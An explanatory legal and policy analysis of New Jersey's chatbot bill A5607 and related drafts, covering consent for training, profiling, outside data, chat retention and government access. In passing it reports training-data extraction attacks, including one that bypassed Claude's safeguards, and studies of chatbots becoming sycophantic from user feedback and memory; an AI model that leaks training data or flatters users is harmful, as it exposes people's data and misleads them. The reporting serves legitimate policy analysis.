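The model bill does not mention withdrawing consent. If the woman agreed in March and changed her mind in June, the company should presumably stop using her chats in new training, because it would no longer have her authorization. The NJDPA explicitly requires a business that relies on consent to make revoking it at least as easy as giving it, and to stop processing the data within 15 days.

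Neither text specifies what should happen to a model the company trained in April. Her question, like everyone else's, would have slightly changed a huge number of weights. The company can delete the stored chat, but the only reliable way to remove its influence on the model is to retrain from a version that predates the chat. The federal version would require a provider to delete a user's chat log or personal data on request, but that clause does not mention models. A user might argue that a model able to repeat her chat still contains her personal data, but that would be hard to prove.

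A company that never had consent might have to delete models trained on the chat logs. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete facial-recognition models it had built with photos from users it had misled. New Jersey's attorney general could seek an injunction under A5607 and might ask a court for a similar order. Retraining a large model is very expensive, so even a small chance of such an order would give companies a strong reason to keep good records of who agreed and when.

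### No penalty for refusing

A provider could not discriminate or retaliate against users who refuse to let it train on their chats. The model bill's examples include denying them a product, charging them a different price, and giving them worse service. A5607's official statement contains the general ban but not the examples.

The rule would stop a company from offering a free plan only to people who agree to training. The company could still end free access or cut the number of free messages, as long as it treated users who agree and users who refuse the same way. It could also keep charging for a better plan, since free users would pay nothing extra for refusing.

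A discount for users who consent to training would probably be illegal, because users who refuse would pay more. OpenAI has offered some developers free usage in return for sharing their data, and a similar offer to individual chatbot users would be risky. California's general privacy law lets a business offer a financial incentive that reasonably reflects the value of the data. The New Jersey bill's stricter rule would protect people with little money from having to trade their privacy for access, but it would also prevent deals that some users would happily accept.

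Product design could also cause compliance problems. In 2025, users of Google's Gemini app could keep their chats out of training by turning off the setting that saved their activity, but they also lost their chat history. That looks like a lower-quality service for users who refuse. Google would need separate controls for chat history and training, which OpenAI already has. A company that reserved early access to a new model for users who shared their chats would have the same problem.

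It is hard to say how much free plans depend on training data. OpenAI also trains by default on the chats of people who pay for its Plus and Pro plans, which suggests that the data is not simply something users give in exchange for free access.

### What companies do now

OpenAI trains on individuals' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model* describes the opt-out, a switch in the data controls labeled "Improve the model for everyone" that is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans. Turning it off keeps only new conversations out of training. Under A5607, OpenAI would have to leave the switch off until the user agreed.

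OpenAI already does roughly this for business and education customers. It does not train on their data by default, and organizations that use its API, the interface through which developers build on its models, can choose to share feedback or other data. But an administrator makes that choice for a whole project or organization. The model bill requires consent from the "user", a natural person, so an employer's decision might not count as consent from the employees who type the questions.

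Other large companies had similar defaults in 2025. Google trained on adults' Gemini chats unless they changed the activity setting. Microsoft trained on consumers' Copilot conversations in the United States unless they opted out, and said it first removed details such as names and phone numbers. Meta used conversations with Meta AI and gave Americans no general way to refuse. Anthropic had not trained on consumers' chats by default, but reversed that policy in August 2025 and asked users to choose.

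Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University compared these practices in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025). They analyzed the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI using a common set of questions drawn mainly from California's privacy law. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some appeared to keep the data indefinitely. The policies often left out basic information about what the companies did. King and colleagues didn't examine the companies' systems, so their findings show what the companies allow themselves to do but not how many chats they use.

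Switching from opt-out to opt-in would probably greatly reduce the number of chats available for training, because most people keep default settings. The closest large experiment is Apple's 2021 requirement that iPhone apps ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Estimates of the share who agreed ranged from about a quarter to about a half, depending on what analysts counted. People might be more willing to help improve a chatbot they like than to help advertisers, or less willing because chats are more intimate. Those who agreed would also differ from those who refused, so a company could collect many programming questions but few about illness or debt.

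### Leaked data and better answers

One reason to require consent is that models can reproduce their training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began producing other text, some of which matched web pages word for word. They spent about $200 on queries and extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data, some containing people's contact details. OpenAI then blocked this type of prompt.

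Later models can still do this. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues recovered 95.8 percent of the first Harry Potter novel almost verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. They recovered 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro without having to bypass safeguards, but only 4 percent from GPT-4.1 before it refused to continue.

These numbers overstate the danger to the woman with the sore knee. A famous novel appears many times in training data, in full and in quotations, and models memorize repeated text much more readily than text that appears once. Her question would probably appear once, without her name, among millions of others. The risk is greater for an unusual string that a user pastes repeatedly, such as a password or a paragraph from an unpublished contract. Consent also matters because staff may read the chats a company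 selects.

Developers argue that real chats make models better. OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that users' content helps make its models more accurate, safer, more capable in general and better at solving users' specific problems. OpenAI gives no figures there, but some published research supports the claim. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models largely on requests customers had submitted, after filtering out personal information. Human raters preferred the answers of one of these models, which had 1.3 billion weights, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The experiment does not separate the value of real requests from that of the human feedback, and the researchers also used some requests that contractors wrote.

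Training on user data can also make a chatbot worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had made it too flattering. The company said a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had probably contributed, because people sometimes favor agreeable answers.

Training on chat logs has real benefits, but companies don't necessarily need everyone's chats. They can pay people to write and rate examples, ask business customers to share data, and use the chats of users who consent. The safety exemption would also preserve some of the most valuable uses. A5607 would hinder training most in areas where rare, realistic problems matter and few users consent.

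### Training under New Jersey and European privacy law

The NJDPA does not specifically require consent for training. A company whose privacy notice names training as a purpose can generally train on a user's question about hotels. The act's opt-outs do not cover training.

The NJDPA's consent rule for sensitive data should protect the knee question, and a warning to keep such information out of chats would not count as consent. But the act also has an exception for internal research to develop or improve products, and a company could argue that this covers training. In June 2025 the state's Division of Consumer Affairs proposed a rule under which the exception would not cover training AI unless the consumer had affirmatively consented. A5607 would put a consent requirement for chats into a statute and extend it to the hotel question and to providers too small to be covered by the act.

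In Europe, the main dispute is whether companies need consent for training at all. AI developers prefer to rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis other than consent, because it lets them use everyone's data except that of people who object. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interests can justify developing AI models. The company must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and show that people's rights do not outweigh it. The last test depends partly on whether people would reasonably expect their data to be used this way.

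Privacy groups such as Vienna-based noyb argue that a company's wish to improve its product cannot outweigh the rights of millions of people who never agreed. A German consumer organization tried to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts, but the Higher Regional Court of Cologne rejected its request for an emergency order in May 2025. The court accepted Meta's reliance on legitimate interests, partly because users could object. Training on private chats is harder for companies to justify because people expect chats to be less exposed than public posts.

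A5607 would therefore be stricter than the GDPR, as these authorities interpret it, except on health and similarly sensitive topics. The GDPR is stricter about data from other sources, which the model bill's definition of training leaves out. Under the board's opinion, a national authority may also order a company to delete a model it developed unlawfully, if lesser measures would not be enough.

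### Training limits in other chatbot bills

Few American chatbot bills require adults' consent before their chat logs are used for training. By November 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) had counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. It marks Michigan's SB 760, which had passed one chamber, as one of the bills that restrict training. Gluck and Fryc surveyed chatbot bills in February and found that a smaller group dealt with training. They described those bills as limiting the use of minors' data, and gave examples from Tennessee, Virginia and Vermont.

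Arizona's HB 2737 is much closer to A5607 because its drafters also used the model bill. The Arizona House of Representatives' *chatbot regulations; personal data; requirements* (2026) has the same definition of training, the same exemptions and a consent rule for adults. But it restricts processing a user's "chat log and personal data", while the model bill uses "or", so a company might claim that it is allowed to train on a de-identified chat. It also requires "freely given information and unambiguous authorization", while the model bill requires consent to be freely given, specific and informed. That looks like an editing mistake, and it could let a company ask for permission in much vaguer terms.

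Arizona's HB 2737 also rearranges the ban on retaliation. In the model bill, the words "for refusing to consent" apply to every example of unfair treatment. In HB 2737, they appear only in the item about lower-quality service, so the bill could be read literally to bar a provider from charging two users different prices for any reason.

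## Limits on profiling and on data from outside the chat

A company can put a user's chats to work without training a model on them. It can save notes about the woman with the sore knee, guess at her temperament, or combine her questions with records from its other products, and then let all of this shape the chatbot's answers. The model bill would restrict each of these. A chatbot provider could not:

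- process a chat log or personal data for profiling "beyond what is necessary to fulfill an express request";
- use a label for a user's personality or behavior that came from profiling, with the same exception;
- use personal data other than input data to shape the chatbot's answers, unless the user's express request makes this necessary and the user has also given affirmative consent.

The official statement that Pizarro reproduces includes the rules on labels and outside data. Its vague item about processing chat logs or personal data probably covers the ban on profiling. EPIC describes a limit on "extensive harmful profiling", but the ban in the January model bill applies even if the profiling is neither extensive nor harmful. Even if the sponsors dropped that ban, the label rule would leave a company few ways to use a personality profile.

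The label rule also covers profiles that somebody else made. If the company bought a data broker's list that marked the woman as impulsive, it could not use that label.

### What counts as profiling

In January, Winters and colleagues defined profiling as processing data "to detect and classify or designate personality and behavioral characteristics of an individual". Labeling a user "outgoing" or "impulsive" clearly fits this definition. Age, income, religion and home town do not describe personality or behavior, so inferring them from chats would apparently not be profiling.

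The word "behavioral" could make the rule too broad. "Prefers short answers" and "usually writes code at night" both describe behavior, so a chatbot that learned such things about a user might break the rule unless the user had asked it to. The narrower June revision by Winters and colleagues would let a chatbot remember that someone likes short answers, but it would also allow labels such as "disorganized".

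Consent alone does not permit profiling; the user has to request something that requires it, such as a personality test. The summary at the front of the June version describes limits on emotional profiles made "without consent", but the rule itself has no consent exception. A company might offer a setting called "Adapt to my personality" and treat switching it on as a request. The model bill doesn't define "express request", and it is unclear whether switching on a setting once would cover every later conversation.

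### Where is my parcel?

The outside-data rule could cause trouble for ordinary customer-service bots. Suppose a customer of the sporting-goods shop types "Where is my parcel?" To answer, the bot has to find the order in the shop's records. The customer gave the shop a name and address at checkout rather than in the chat, so the order record is personal data but not input data.

The customer has made an express request that the bot cannot answer without the order record, so the bot may look up that order. It does not need to read the customer's earlier purchases and could not use them to recommend new running shoes.

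The bot also needs affirmative consent. The customer's question doesn't count as consent, because the provider has to ask for it separately. The bot would have to ask "May I look up your order?" before reporting that the parcel is in Newark. One yes could probably cover later lookups, because the definition allows consent to a "practice" as well as to a single act. If the customer said no, the shop could offer a link to its normal tracking page.

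This extra step has little value, because the customer wants the shop to look up the order and a human clerk could do so without asking permission. Under the GDPR, the shop could normally use the order data without consent because it needs the data to carry out the contract of sale. The legislature could drop the consent condition when users ask about their own accounts and keep it for data from brokers or unrelated services.

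The rule would also affect smaller conveniences, such as a chatbot greeting a signed-in user by name, because the chatbot would be using account data without being asked to.

### How chatbots remember users

A language model starts each conversation with no record of the last one. To give a chatbot a memory, the provider's software saves information between conversations, either as short notes or as a searchable store of old chats. When the user asks something new, the software picks out saved material that seems relevant and adds it to the model's input.

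ChatGPT uses both methods. It keeps a list of saved memories that users can read and delete, and in April 2025 OpenAI also let it draw on past conversations more generally. Users cannot see everything the software takes from those conversations, but they can turn the feature off or open a temporary chat. Google turned on a similar feature in Gemini by default in August 2025. Anthropic at first had Claude search old chats only when a user asked, then added a running summary that users can read and edit.

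Under the model bill, a chatbot would not need consent to recall what a user typed, because that is input data. Memory could therefore stay on by default.

Companies would find it harder to keep personalizing chatbots with data from their other products. Meta announced in January 2025 that its assistant could use a person's Facebook profile and recently watched videos to tailor recommendations. Under the model bill, Meta would need affirmative consent and an express request that made the data necessary. Google was more cautious in January 2026 with Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on services such as Gmail and Google Photos if the user connects them. But connecting Gmail would, at best, satisfy only the consent condition. Answering "When is my flight?" requires the user's email, but answering "Suggest a restaurant" probably does not, even if old bookings would improve the suggestion.

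### From a sore knee to "anxious"

Suppose the woman's chatbot has a memory, and she keeps using it after her question in March.

| What happens | What it is under the model bill |
|---|---|
| In March she types that her left knee hurts on the stairs. | Input data |
| The software saves the note "left knee hurts on stairs". | A record of input data, so part of a chat log |
| In May she asks for a weekend hike, and the chatbot suggests a flat one because of her knee. | A use of input data, which needs no consent |
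| In June she asks late at night about a mole, a headache and a skipped heartbeat. The software adds the note "anxious". | An inference, and very probably profiling |
| In July the chatbot answers a question about a rash with extra reassurance because of that note. | A use of a profiling label, and of personal data other than input data |

The company could not add the June note or use it in July, because she never asked for anything that required a judgment of her personality. The company might reply that "anxious" describes a passing mood, but that argument is less convincing because the software kept the note past the next morning.

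Inferences about things other than personality or behavior are not profiling. If the software had noted "possible arthritis", it would have inferred a health condition. The outside-data rule would still stop the chatbot from using that note in its answers unless she requested it and consented, because she never typed it. If she had typed "I'm an anxious person, so please be gentle", the company could save and use her statement.

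The rules are harder to apply when the software writes no note. A language model can respond soothingly to a worried message without labeling anyone, but it may still represent the user internally. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of an open Llama model. They could detect its apparent estimates of a user's age, gender, education and economic status, and change its answers by altering those estimates. The drafters probably didn't consider whether a pattern of this kind "designates" a characteristic, and treating it as profiling would make the rule almost impossible to follow.

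Read literally, the outside-data rule also covers the chatbot's own answers, which the user did not provide. The woman would have to consent before the chatbot could build on exercises it suggested a minute earlier. The January summary says the rule restricts data "from outside of chatbot interactions", so a court would probably reject the literal reading. But the company could then argue that "possible arthritis" also came from inside the chat. Changing "input data" to "the user's chat log" in this rule would solve both problems, because a chat log includes the chatbot's answers but not the company's inferences about the user.

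### What models can infer from text

Language models are good at guessing facts about people from their writing. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich collected comments by 520 Reddit users. Human readers inferred attributes such as location, income, age, sex and occupation, and language models then did the same from the text alone. GPT-4's first guess matched the human readers' answer about 85 percent of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched about 95 percent of the time. Small clues were often enough, such as a mention of a traffic maneuver common in Melbourne.

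The 85 percent figure is based on attributes that the human readers had felt fairly sure about, and the researchers did not check those labels with the Reddit users. It does not mean that a model could do this for 85 percent of chatbot users. Someone who asks only for recipes gives away less, while someone who has used the same chatbot for a year may give away much more.

Personality is harder to infer. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* (2024), Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate the personalities of 1,000 people from their Facebook posts. They reported an average correlation of 0.29 between the models' ratings and the people's scores on a personality test. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

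Peters, Moran Cerf and Matz then tested live conversations in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024). The average correlation between the model's guesses and users' personality scores was 0.44 when a GPT-4 chatbot tried to draw out information about personality, but only 0.12 when it behaved like an ordinary helpful assistant. At 0.12, a guess is barely better than assuming that everyone is average. The conversations were short and the models are now old, so a current chatbot with months of saved chats would probably do better.

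Judging by these studies, the model bill's profiling rule targets the guesses that models make least reliably. A wrong label can still harm someone, but the definition leaves out the more accurate guesses, about income or home town. The outside-data rule would keep those guesses out of the chatbot's answers, but the company could still make them and use them elsewhere, for example to decide which users to offer a discount.

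### Personal data and manipulation

The main argument for these rules is that chatbots with less personal data should be less manipulative. In testimony for SB 827, a Maryland bill based on the same model, EPIC (2026) went further, claiming that providers already use details such as a user's mental health, substance abuse or family problems to develop manipulative chatbots. The testimony cites no evidence for this. NetChoice, a trade association of large internet companies, argued instead that the data rules in a Hawaii chatbot bill, SB 3001, including a ban on profiling to increase engagement, had no meaningful connection to safety.

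Experiments have given mixed results on whether personal data makes a chatbot more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved toward its position were 81 percent higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, GPT-4 did not clearly outperform humans. But Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025) and found that personalization increased persuasion by less than one percentage point. Training and prompting a model to persuade had much larger effects.

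These experiments used brief political conversations, but the supporters worry about relationships that last for months. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) is closer to that concern. Shomik Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and tested whether models agreed with users too readily. Of the kinds of context tested, a memory profile of the user tended to increase this excessive agreement the most, with a 45 percent increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

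NetChoice's claim that there is no meaningful connection therefore looks too strong. But a profile could increase flattery without any personality labels, and the model bill would still allow a memory built entirely from what the user had typed.

### The exemption for user safety

Providers look for signs of danger in chats, and a strict ban on profiling might prevent this. The model bill's definition of profiling therefore excludes "processing of chat logs for purposes of user safety" and processing needed to comply with the bill.

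A typical system runs a small classifier on each message to estimate how likely the user is to be suicidal. If the score is high enough, the chatbot may show a crisis line or pass the conversation to a more careful model. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that was over a million people.

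The exemption has a serious gap. Because safety processing is not "profiling", the labels it produces are not "created through profiling", so the ban on using such labels does not literally apply to them. A company could label a user emotionally dependent for safety reasons, then use that label to decide when to offer a more expensive subscription. The legislature could prevent this by allowing companies to use safety labels only for safety.

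The outside-data rule has the opposite problem, since it has no safety exemption. If the software noted on Monday that a user seemed suicidal, that note would be an inference, so the chatbot could not use it on Tuesday without a request and consent, though it could still respond to what the user had typed on Monday. The rule would also make it harder to give users the right local emergency number based on their phone's location, or to make answers more cautious when account data suggests that a user is a child. A court might excuse such uses because the bill would also require providers to reduce risks to users, but an explicit exemption would be safer.

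### Would liability lead to more monitoring?

Reclaim the Net, a website that campaigns against online censorship and surveillance, objects that A5607's strict liability could push providers to monitor users more closely.

Under an ordinary negligence rule, a company could stop at a reasonable level of monitoring and cite it as a defense. Strict liability would remove that defense, so the company would save money by adding monitoring as long as it cost less than the injuries it prevented. The safety exemption would remove one legal obstacle to this extra monitoring. NetChoice raised a related concern about a Minnesota chatbot bill, SF 4997, arguing that surveillance may deter vulnerable people from seeking support.

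Some monitoring already goes beyond automated checks. OpenAI said in August 2025 that human reviewers looked at conversations where users appeared to be planning to hurt others, and that it might tell the police about an imminent threat. At the time, it did not report self-harm cases, citing users' privacy.

EPIC's *New Jersey Wants “Accountable” Chatbots, But At What Privacy Cost?*, a short notice of Reclaim the Net's article, includes the supporters' argument that major chatbot companies should be liable because they have shown they "will not voluntarily prioritize user safety over profits". This is a reason for liability, but it does not address the worry about monitoring.

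A better answer from supporters would be that companies can prevent many injuries by changing how a chatbot behaves toward everyone, for instance by training it not to discuss methods of suicide. Companies can do much of the monthly risk assessment with invented conversations. The bill would also limit how they use the results of monitoring, because they could not sell chat logs or use them to choose ads. More monitoring could also increase a company's legal risk by creating records showing that it knew about a danger.

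The objection is still partly right, because some dangers can be seen only by following one person's conversations over time. Strict liability would probably increase monitoring of vulnerable users, and the exemption does not require providers to use the least intrusive method.

### Profiling under New Jersey and European privacy law

The NJDPA defines profiling more broadly than the model bill but regulates less of it. The New Jersey Legislature's *Requires notification to consumers of collection and disclosure of personal data* (2023), the bill that became the act, defines profiling to include automated processing that evaluates or predicts someone's economic situation, health, preferences, interests, reliability, behavior, location or movements. Automatically labeling a user as "anxious" or as having "possible arthritis" would qualify.

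But consumers can opt out only of profiling that feeds into decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects". The act limits these to decisions that provide or deny certain things, such as loans, housing, insurance, education, jobs, health care and essential goods. Making a chatbot more soothing because of a label is not such a decision. The act's consent rule for sensitive data might protect the woman better, if "anxious" reveals a mental health condition.

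People may have to opt out of profiling with each company separately, because a late amendment removed it from the universal opt-out that businesses must accept for targeted ads and data sales. The act requires a business to write an assessment before profiling that has a foreseeable risk of harms such as unfair treatment, financial injury or an offensive intrusion on privacy. The state can demand to see the assessment, but the public cannot.

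A large rental company might use a chatbot to score applicants' reliability from how they write. The NJDPA would allow this until an applicant opted out, but the model bill would probably prohibit it altogether, because the applicant asked for an apartment and did not request a personality score.

From 1 August 2027, a separate New Jersey law, the Fair Price Protection Act, will ban using personal data to set grocery prices, according to the law firm Orrick. A5607 would also apply to other shops, but only if they relied on a label for personality or behavior.

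The GDPR defines profiling almost the same way the NJDPA does, but its rules apply to all profiling, whether or not it leads to an important decision. If a company relies on legitimate interests to justify profiling, people can object, and the company must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. The stricter rules for health data can also cover inferences, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can count as sensitive even if it reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly.

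Article 22 of the GDPR adds a stricter rule for decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company can make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. The person can also demand human review, unless a law authorizes the decision. In 2023 the same court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The rental company's reliability score could fall under this rule even if an employee signed every rejection letter.

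Both existing laws would also help the woman find out about the "anxious" note by giving her access to her personal data. The January model bill would let her download only her chat logs, which do not include the company's inferences about her. Winters and colleagues extended this right to personal data in June, but A5607's official statement mentions only chat logs.

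## The two-year limit on keeping chat logs

A5607 would bar a provider from keeping a user's chat log "for longer than two years unless required by law", according to the official statement, which Pizarro reproduces. The rules on advertising, training and profiling would not by themselves limit how long a provider could store conversations.

That is much shorter than the limits in the related drafts. Winters and colleagues allowed ten years in January, and Winters and colleagues cut this to five in June. The federal version, which Foushee sponsored with Representative Greg Casar according to a July press release by EPIC (2026), also allows five. The drafts differ on users' rights and government access too:

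| Draft | Longest retention | What users can download | What users can have deleted | What the government needs to demand chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model bill, January 2026 | 10 years | Chat logs | Nothing | Wiretap warrant |
| Model bill, June 2026 | 5 years | Chat logs and personal data | Nothing | Wiretap warrant |
| Federal version, July 2026 | 5 years | Chat logs | Chat logs and personal data | Wiretap warrant |
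| A5607, October 2026 | 2 years | Chat logs | Official statement mentions no right | Official statement mentions no rule |

### Why two years, and with which exceptions

The official statement does not explain why the limit is two years. The sponsors may have borrowed the number from New Jersey's two-year deadline for suing over most personal injuries, although the two periods fit together badly. They may also have wanted a limit that would soon require companies to delete chats. The public has been able to use ChatGPT only since November 2022, so a ten-year limit would not force OpenAI to delete any of those chats until late 2032.

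The model bill lets a provider keep a log for longer than two years if this is "necessary to comply with this Act" or if the law otherwise requires it. The official statement mentions only the second exception. Giella writes that the bill would "generally" limit retention to two years, which fits either version.

The missing words probably matter little, because A5607 would itself be a law, so any retention it required would be "required by law". They could matter if a provider wanted to keep three years of chats to check for harms that develop slowly, such as emotional dependence. The provider could argue that it needs old chats to do good monthly risk checks, but it would struggle to show that the law requires it to keep them.

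Other laws require some businesses to keep records for more than two years. Federal securities rules, for example, make brokerages keep many business communications for at least three years, and these may include transcripts of a chatbot discussing trades with customers. Neither a promise in a contract nor a company's wish to keep records in case someone sues would be a legal requirement in this sense.

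### When the two years begin

The woman with the sore knee asked her question on 1 March 2027, so the company would have to delete the question, the answer and the saved copy by about 1 March 2029.

The deletion date is less clear if she keeps returning to the same conversation. Suppose she adds a message every month until December 2028. Under the model bill, each message is a separate chat log with its own two-year limit. The company would delete the conversation gradually, from her first messages in March 2029 to her last ones in December 2030.

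Counting the two years separately for each message fits both the definition and the purpose of the rule better than counting from the last message. A provider might prefer to count from the last message because "log" ordinarily suggests a whole transcript. But some people talk to a companion chatbot in a single thread for years, and these are some of the most intimate chats that companies hold. If every new message restarted the two-year period, the provider could keep the whole thread for as long as the user kept chatting.

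It is also unclear what would happen to chats that already exist when the law takes effect. If it took effect on 1 March 2027 and the two years ran from the date of each message, messages from before March 2025 would be over the limit on the first day. Providers could argue that the two years should start on the effective date, since New Jersey courts usually presume that new laws apply only to the future. But the rule is about keeping a log, which providers would still be doing after the law took effect. A delayed start for old chats would settle the question and give users time to save what they want.

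### Backups, training sets and saved notes

A backup of a chat is also a record of it, and the model bill has no exception for backups. Companies usually overwrite their backups after some weeks or months. A company that keeps backups for 90 days would have to delete the original chat after about 21 months so that the last backup is gone by the two-year limit. It could instead encrypt each month's chats with a separate key and destroy the key after two years, which would make every copy unreadable at once. The bill doesn't specify whether unreadable data is still a chat log, but a court would have little reason to object to this method.

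The company would also have to delete any copy in a training set. The woman's consent to training would let the company use her question, but it would not extend the two-year limit. Removing her name might not let the company keep the chat longer either, since even an anonymous chat can be a chat log. The company could probably keep a model already trained on her question, because a model's weights are not a record of a conversation in the ordinary sense.

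Notes in a chatbot's memory are harder to track. The company would have to delete the note "left knee hurts on stairs" along with the user's question. But if the chatbot later suggests a flat hike because of her knee, that suggestion is a new chat log with a later date. A chatbot that mentions her knee every few months would keep the information in logs less than two years old.

The largest gap is that the limit covers chat logs but not other personal data, including inferences drawn from the chats. The company could delete her question and keep the label "possible arthritis" indefinitely. Extending the limit to all personal data would be too broad, since a provider needs a current customer's email address for as long as the account exists. The legislature could instead require providers to delete inferences along with the chats they came from.

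### Users who want to keep old chats

Many people use a chatbot to store their work. A novelist may have three years of drafts in one account, and a small business may have uploaded its manuals. The drafts and manuals are input data, so the two-year limit would apply to them.

Neither the model bill nor the official statement has an exception for a user who asks the provider to keep a chat. The novelist could download the drafts before the deadline. Uploading them again would make them new input data with another two years, but a "keep this chat" button would be simpler. The official statement also does not mention any duty to warn users before their chats are deleted.

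The case for a firm limit is that people rarely review old data and companies are good at getting permission. A provider could ask every user to tick "keep my chats forever", and many would. A narrower exception could require the user to choose individual chats and renew the choice every two years.

### Would providers have to keep logs for downloading?

A5607 would let users download their chat logs "at any time". The January model bill limits this right to logs "that a chatbot provider has retained". The official statement on A5607 lacks that condition and says a provider must "retain in a portable and readily-usable format" any of the user's chat logs and make them available.

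The sponsors may have meant this only as a rule about format, requiring any logs a provider keeps to be readable by people and ordinary software. But the wording could also mean that a provider must keep every log so that the user can download it, which would make two years both the minimum and the maximum retention period.

The second reading would have the odd result of a privacy law forcing companies to store more conversations. A5607 would make ChatGPT's temporary chats illegal, because OpenAI normally deletes them within 30 days. The sporting-goods shop would have to store every question about opening hours and find a way to return the transcript to a customer who never signed in.

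A court would probably choose the first reading for that reason. The U.S. House text avoids the problem by applying its format rule only to a provider "that retains" a user's chat log. New Jersey's sponsors may have tried to write something similar and accidentally left out the condition. If the bill's text has the same wording as the statement, adding "that it has retained" would fix the problem.

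Large providers already let users export their chats, so the download duty would mostly affect smaller ones. They would also have to check the identity of anyone requesting a download, because a chat history may contain years of questions about health and money, and anyone who got into the account could download all of it in one file.

### Deletion on request

The official statement does not mention a right to have chats deleted early. The federal version includes this right, but neither version of the model bill does.

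New Jersey users of large chatbots already have a right to deletion under the NJDPA. A business normally has 45 days to respond and can take another 45 if it reasonably needs them. The right covers inferences as well as chats, so the woman could ask the company to delete both her question and the inference "possible arthritis". The shop's customers would probably have no such right, because the shop is too small for the NJDPA to apply. The shop could keep their chats for two years even if they asked it to delete them.

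The federal version lets a provider keep a log beyond five years when the law requires it, but its clause on deletion requests contains no exceptions. A fraudster could ask the provider to delete the chats in which he planned a fraud, and nothing in the clause would let the provider refuse. A court would probably read in an exception for evidence that the provider has a legal duty to preserve. If New Jersey added a deletion right, it would be easier to write that exception into the text than to rely on courts to infer it.

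### What providers keep now

Several large companies would have to change their practices. OpenAI keeps a ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it, then normally removes it from its systems within 30 days. The company would have to start automatically deleting chats that users don't delete themselves.

In August 2025, Anthropic extended its retention period to five years for users who allow training on their chats. The longer period applied to new chats and to old ones that a user resumed. For users who refuse, Anthropic removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. A5607 would require Anthropic to cut the five-year period to two. Long retention helps developers because a model can take a year or more to develop, and a stable set of data makes successive models easier to compare. A two-year limit would cover one development cycle but perhaps not two.

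In 2025, Google deleted Gemini activity after 18 months by default, which would comply with the limit. But users could also choose 36 months or no automatic deletion, and Google kept chats that human reviewers had seen for up to three years, separately from the user's account. Google would have to stop offering the two longer options. It would also have to delete reviewed chats sooner, unless it could show that they no longer belonged to any user. Microsoft kept Copilot conversations for 18 months by default, so it would have little to change.

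In 2025, Anthropic said it could keep chats for up to two years if it had flagged them for breaking its usage policy, and could keep the scores from its safety classifiers for up to seven. The two-year period for chats would just fit within A5607's limit. The scores are probably personal data rather than chat logs, so the limit would not cover them. After two years, the company would still know that its software had once marked a user as dangerous, but with the chats deleted, neither the company nor the user could check why.

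### Security and leaks

Deleting old chats also limits what can leak. Someone who uses a chatbot steadily for ten years would have about a fifth as many stored conversations under a two-year limit as under a ten-year one.

Recent chats can still do a lot of harm if they leak. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database of more than a million log entries, including readable chats, open to anyone on the internet. The entries dated from 6 January, less than a month before Wiz found them, so a two-year limit would not have required DeepSeek to delete any of them.

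The bill separately requires a data security program, which addresses that kind of failure more directly. The program would need administrative safeguards, such as limiting which employees can open chats; technical ones, such as encryption; and physical ones, such as locks on server rooms. These would have to be proportionate to the volume and nature of the data, so the shop could do much less than OpenAI. The NJDPA already requires something very similar from the businesses it covers.

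The January model bill also requires a provider to publish the written program on its website. A detailed public description of a company's defenses could help an attacker. The federal version requires only a published summary and gives providers a year to prepare. The official statement on A5607 does not mention publication.

Another clause in the model bill could discourage good security by barring providers from stating that chats are confidential. The clause is in a section meant to stop chatbots from posing as doctors or lawyers. It is sensible for most chatbots, because staff may read the chats and courts can order their disclosure. But a provider that encrypted saved chats so that its own staff could not read them might not be allowed to tell users so.

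### Police and other government access

The model bill's warrant rule is stricter than the rule for an ordinary search warrant. An ordinary warrant requires probable cause, which roughly means good reason to believe that a search will turn up evidence of a crime. The bill's federal version requires a warrant under the federal wiretap statute, which was designed for listening to live calls. Under that statute, the judge must also find that the case involves a crime on the statute's list, and that ordinary methods of investigation have failed, are unlikely to work or would be too dangerous.

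In 2023 New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled that police needed a wiretap order, not just a search warrant, to make Facebook hand over the contents of accounts every 15 minutes as users wrote them. That ruling concerned future messages, while the model bill would apply the same kind of standard to conversations that ended months ago.

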